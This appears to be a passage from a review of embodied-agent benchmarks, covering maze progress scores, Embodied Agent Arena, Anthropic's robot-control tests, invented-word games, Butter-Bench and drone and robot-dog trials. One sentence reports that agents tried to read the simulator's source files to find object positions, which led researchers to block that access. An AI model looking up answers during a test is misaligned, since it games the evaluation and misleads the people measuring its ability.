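If a maze takes 40 actions to solve and the agent stops when it still needs 30, its progress is 0.25. An agent that stops next to the goal scores low if a locked door is in the way, because it still needs many actions to reach the goal.

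Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B each tried 50 mazes once. Claude solved four of the 150 episodes, and the other two models solved two in total. Forty-five mazes went unsolved. The table groups the results by the solver's shortest solution.

| Actions needed | Episodes | Solved | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or fewer | 39 | 5 | 0.287 |
| 31–45 | 30 | 1 | 0.240 |
| 46–60 | 15 | 0 | 0.141 |
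| 61 or more | 66 | 0 | 0.070 |

Longer mazes were harder to finish, but agents seem to have got stuck after a similar number of useful actions whatever the maze's length. Progress is a share of that length, so the score falls in longer mazes even if agents get equally far, and the drop doesn't show that they performed worse. Multiplying each score by a typical length for its row gives roughly six to nine useful actions in every group.

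### Undiscovered switches

No model solved any of the 105 episodes with a switch and a gate. To open a gate, the agent has to stand on the switch and use the "toggle" command, which also opens doors. The models stood on a working switch in 38 of these episodes. They used the command 132 times, but it flipped a switch only twice and opened doors 15 times.

Guruprasad and colleagues conclude that the models don't discover what unfamiliar objects do. A key has the same colour as its door, which suggests a connection, while a switch is just a circle on the floor.

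The researchers' preparatory tests make this less certain. On 15 other mazes, the three models solved 27 of 45 episodes when they received both a picture and a written description of the current state. Explaining how every mechanism works didn't help, as they then solved 25. Removing the written description cut the number to five. The main experiment also used pictures alone, so much of the low score is probably due to difficulty in reading the pictures, and the models may not have recognised the circle as something they could use.

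Explaining the switches to models that see only pictures would be a clearer test. The preparatory tests couldn't cover this combination because each differed from the same baseline in only one way. Guruprasad and colleagues chose the picture-only version deliberately and warn that its scores are not general estimates of ability.

The models also got stuck in different ways. The software stopped 139 of the 150 episodes because the agent's position, inventory and surroundings had not changed for 30 steps. Of Claude's last 30 actions before a failure, 91% were attempts to drive into a wall. Kimi increasingly returned to places it had already visited, and Qwen kept turning without reaching new cells.

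These habits may need different remedies, but they may not be the model's fault alone. When Claude walks into a wall, it gets no message that the move failed, so it has to notice that the pictures before and after are the same. Adding such a message would show how much of the problem comes from the interface.

### Tasks that fail after their steps succeed

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, tested ten agents on the 1,000 cases of Embodied Agent Arena. (This is a different team from those that made EmbodiedCLBench and BenchTrace.) Some cases only require the agent to answer questions about images, while others require it to act.

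Qwen-Max and GPT-6 Astra answered almost the same share of the spatial questions correctly (68.9% and 69.4%), but Qwen-Max completed 36.9% of the 157 planning tasks, compared with 80.3% for Astra. Good answers about a scene are therefore weak evidence that a model can choose a series of actions in it.

In the tasks from CALVIN, a robot arm has to achieve five goals in a row. Five of the ten models reached the first goal in seven or eight of their ten episodes, but they reached the third in anywhere from zero to seven. All ten models together reached the fifth in only nine of 100 episodes.

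An agent can lose what it has already achieved. In one sequence, DeepSeek's model lifted a block, lost it while carrying it, and didn't start stacking until the 28th round, while Opus 5.5 started in the 13th. Both finished, but DeepSeek's model needed 37 of its 40 rounds, so another such loss could have made it fail.

The agents controlled the arm by writing code, and 65 of the 100 episodes contained a code error. The agents got code running again in 62 of these but reached all five goals in only three. Code errors can't be the whole problem, because 24 of 30 episodes without them also failed.

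Some failures depend on how the simulator defines success. In one ALFRED task, DeepSeek's model cleaned a bar of soap and put it in "Bathtub", but the task required "BathtubBasin". Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, then moved the soap to "BathtubBasin" and passed. Most people would say the soap was in the bath in either place. The task tests whether an agent can discover the simulator's naming rules, which is a useful skill, but a different one from knowing how to put soap in a bath.

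In eight other tasks, a simulated body had to sit down, and no model succeeded. Gemini 4 Argon came within 20 cm of its target and gave the "sit" command in seven of them, and Astra did so in five. On one couch, two models declared that they were seated and stopped. Huang and colleagues treat this as a mistake about when to stop. But the hidden check doesn't show which condition the agents missed, and without any successes we can't rule out a fault in the task. A scripted solution that passes would show that the task can be completed.

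### Four ways to control a robot

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, describe Anthropic's tests of 12 models with four kinds of control:

- **Direct control:** The model chooses each force or movement itself.
- **Written controller:** The model writes a program, which then controls the robot.
- **Trained policy:** The model gives instructions to a separately trained robot policy, or corrects its movements.
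- **Supervised training:** The model designs the rewards and other settings for training a new policy.

With direct control of a simulated arm, the models completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks. They did much better when a trained policy, MolmoAct, proposed movements that they could accept or change. These higher scores were due to the policy, since MolmoAct did better alone than when any of the models could change its movements.

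The result was different on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself. Several models completed some of them with its help, and Claude Mythos Preview did best. To measure what a model contributes, researchers therefore need to subtract the policy's own score and include tasks on which it needs help.

The other kinds of control also changed which models did well. With written controllers, the best models kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, but none got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. Nearly all the models did worse at simple control problems when they trained a policy than when they wrote a program. GPT-5.4 was fairly weak with the other methods, but it was the only model that consistently trained a good policy for TwinFlipper, a new pinball-like game.

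Small aids sometimes mattered more than the choice of model. Mythos Preview completed 6% of tasks in a ten-task subset with direct control, and 32% when it could move a cursor over the gripper's camera image and ask which object was under the cursor and how far away it was. Depth maps and object outlines made little difference. Much of the apparently poor motor control was therefore difficulty locating objects.

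Berman and colleagues also tested perception and memory separately. Replacing the pictures with written descriptions helped older Claude models but slightly lowered the performance of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the newer models were getting useful details from the pictures. Deleting most of the history in an arm task clearly lowered performance only for Opus 4.6. Deleting history lowered performance much more in MAGMA-Bench, where a skill interface removes motor control and the tasks need longer memory.

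These scores are already out of date. Without Hu and colleagues' interface, GPT-6 Astra scored 93% on six tasks, three of them from the same family as Anthropic's kitchen tasks. The set-ups differ, but the gap in success rates is very large.

### Learning in Anthropic's tests

Berman and colleagues report that newer Claude models learn better from failed attempts. On simple control problems, most models' first attempts were about equally good, but the newer models' best attempts were much better. This is weak evidence of learning because a best score can rise through luck alone.

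Better evidence comes from a test in which the models had to plan a robot's whole route through an L-shaped hallway from a map, without a camera. They generally struggled at first but improved with practice runs on the same course, and Mythos Preview did well after one practice run. On a harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded even after 20. The models could correct a particular route, but there is no sign that they became better at planning new ones.

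### What pausing the simulator leaves out

In the direct-control tests with simple machines and legged robots, Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the model thought. Legged robots need about 83 commands per second, but the models could give only 0.2 to 0.4, even without extended reasoning. At that rate, a model would need 7 to 14 minutes to produce the roughly 166 commands for two seconds of balancing.

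A real robot would fall before the second command arrived. Even on a slower task, the picture would be out of date by the time the model responded. Pausing while the model thinks also removes any penalty for slow responses, so we can't tell from the scores whether a slow, careful model would do better than a quick one. The results are upper estimates of what the models could do if they responded instantly.

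Berman and colleagues didn't pause the simulator for the arm, which can safely wait for its next command. A written controller or trained policy also reduces the problem of delay because it can react while the model is thinking. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) still lists delay and reliability as the main limits of robots controlled by language models, although he thinks developers can probably overcome both. Hu and colleagues' agents are also limited by delay and can't do tasks such as catching a ball.

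### What the model already knew

A model may know from its training that cups go in cupboards and that a microwave door must be open before food goes in. This knowledge is useful in a new kitchen, so success there doesn't necessarily show learning. Subtracting the score of an agent with no experience removes what the model could already do. But prior knowledge also helps the model understand new experience, such as by guessing that a locked cupboard needs a key, and the subtraction doesn't remove that help.

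Researchers have several ways to limit the effect of prior knowledge, but each leaves something out:

- **Invented rules:** The model can't recall a solution to something that has never existed. Berman and colleagues created TwinFlipper for this reason. Newer Claude models wrote better programs for it than older ones, so their progress can't come only from having read about standard problems. They still knew about bouncing balls and pinball machines.
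- **Counterintuitive rules:** In Learn2Play Bench's office game, common sense leads the agent astray, so it has to learn from feedback. But an agent may fail because it can't learn the rule or because it learns the rule and then falls back on old habits.
- **Little-used simulators:** The model is less likely to know the rooms and commands. Ordinary household knowledge still applies, though, and learning the commands can look like learning the tasks, as may have happened in EmbodiedCLBench.
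- **Private tasks:** As with ARC-AGI-3's private games, developers can't train on the tasks themselves, though they can train on similar ones. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* used Drone-Bench, which Andon Labs ran without giving Anthropic access.

An agent's score can overstate its ability if the agent can look up the answer during the test. Hu and colleagues blocked access to files and the internet because agents sometimes tried to read the simulator's source files to find the exact positions of objects.

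### Familiar homes and invented words

*Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Rably, Inat Aphone* (Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) tests prior knowledge with AdventureGame, a text game about delivering household objects. Some versions replace familiar words with invented ones. The easy version replaces three nouns and one verb, and explains the verb. The medium version replaces nine nouns and three verbs without explaining them. The hard version replaces all nouns, verbs and descriptions of objects' states.

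The table gives success in per cent. Each figure comes from 16 games, so one game is worth about six points.

| Model | Familiar words, easy | Invented words, easy | Invented words, medium | Invented words, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| o3-mini | 75 | 88 | 44 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 81 | 44 | 44 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63 | 69 | 38 | 13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56 | 44 | 19 | 44 |
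| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 | 44 | 25 | 0 |

Most models did much worse on the medium version than with familiar words, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not. Its higher scores with invented words could be due to chance, but they show that it could work out new words from the game's replies, since it had no other way to learn the unexplained verbs.

O3-mini won all seven of the medium games it finished, so its 44% score does not simply reflect a failure to learn. The other nine games ended because it ran out of turns or wrote a command in the wrong format. If it was still working out the words when it ran out of turns, a limit higher than 50 might have raised its score considerably.

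The hard version isn't a fair comparison with the others because its layout and tasks are simpler. It has only four rooms in a row and no hidden objects, and the player changes the state of objects instead of delivering them. This may be why o3-mini did twice as well on it as on the medium version. To isolate the effect of the invented words, researchers would need to give agents the same rooms and goals with and without them.

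Even then, the test would control for only part of the models' prior knowledge, because once an agent works out that "aphon" means "put", the easy and medium versions behave like an ordinary home. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the human baseline is a single person, who won every game they tried.

### Butter-Bench

The games and simulators leave out much of what happens in a real home. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a real wheeled robot that had to deliver butter. The robot could avoid obstacles and follow a route by itself, so the test focused on planning and judgement. Three people controlled the same robot with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the building in advance. The table shows the success rates (%) of the people and the three best models.

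| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Identify the bag with the butter | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Notice that the user has moved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait until the user takes the butter | 20 | 20 | 20 | 67 |
| Plan a route in short stages | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Make the whole delivery | 40 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
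| Average | 40 | 37 | 30 | 95 |

Each model tried each task five times. Gemini's average comes from 12 successes in 30 attempts, which fits a true rate between about 25% and 58%. That rate is clearly below the human score, but the differences between the three models could easily be due to chance. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Opus 4.1's 60% on route planning to luck. The models kept aiming straight through walls, and repeated failures sometimes left the robot around the right corner.

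The first five tasks are meant to be the parts of the whole delivery, but GPT-5 scored 0% on two of these tasks and still succeeded in 40% of deliveries. The whole delivery evidently didn't need both of the abilities that those two tasks test. For example, it had no limit on the length of each movement, so the robot didn't have to split its route into stages.

The low scores come from 2025 models. In 2026, Hu and colleagues reported 24 successes in 25 trials with GPT-6 Astra on a real mobile robot. The robot turned on a lamp, put a toy in a drawer, folded a towel, wiped a table and opened a basket. The toy and the drawer were too far apart for the robot to see both at once, so the agent had to remember where they were.

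With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 99%. Even so, these results make Butter-Bench a poor guide to how well current models can navigate and use objects. They don't replace Butter-Bench's results on dealing with people, because none of the five tasks involved a user who had moved or had to take something from the robot.

### From simulators to real robots

Researchers need to try the same tasks in simulation and in reality to find out whether simulated results hold. Anthropic and Andon Labs came close to this with a drone that had to find and follow a person in an office. They divided the job into five simulated tasks: building a map, locating the drone, flying between rooms, detecting the person and following them. They compared the models with software that Andon Labs' engineers wrote with the help of coding agents.

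In its best run, Claude Fable 5 matched the engineers' software on every task except building the map. Averaged over ten runs, it matched the software on only three of the five tasks. On the real drone, it detected and followed the person better than the software did. But errors in its map spread to the later stages, and it flew the drone at a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. The simulated tests correctly identified map building as the weakest part, but the model, which had succeeded at flying between rooms in those tests, failed when that stage depended on its own map.

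*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) found a gap between programming a real robot and controlling it. Claude Opus 4.7 completed four tasks with a robot dog, including connecting to its sensors, in under ten minutes on average. The faster of two human teams had taken 181 minutes the year before, with help from an older Claude model. But Opus 4.7 couldn't write a program to push a ball gently back to its starting place, which requires constant small corrections. The human teams had also failed to write one, although people could do the job by hand with a controller.

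Berman and colleagues repeated one of their simulated navigation tasks with a real robot dog, which had to walk to a table marked with a blue X. As in the simulator, models most often failed by stopping too far from the table. The real building also caused a new kind of error when Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until the researchers stopped the robot. They ran too few real trials to compare success rates, so the evidence that the real and simulated results agree is limited to the kinds of mistakes the models made.
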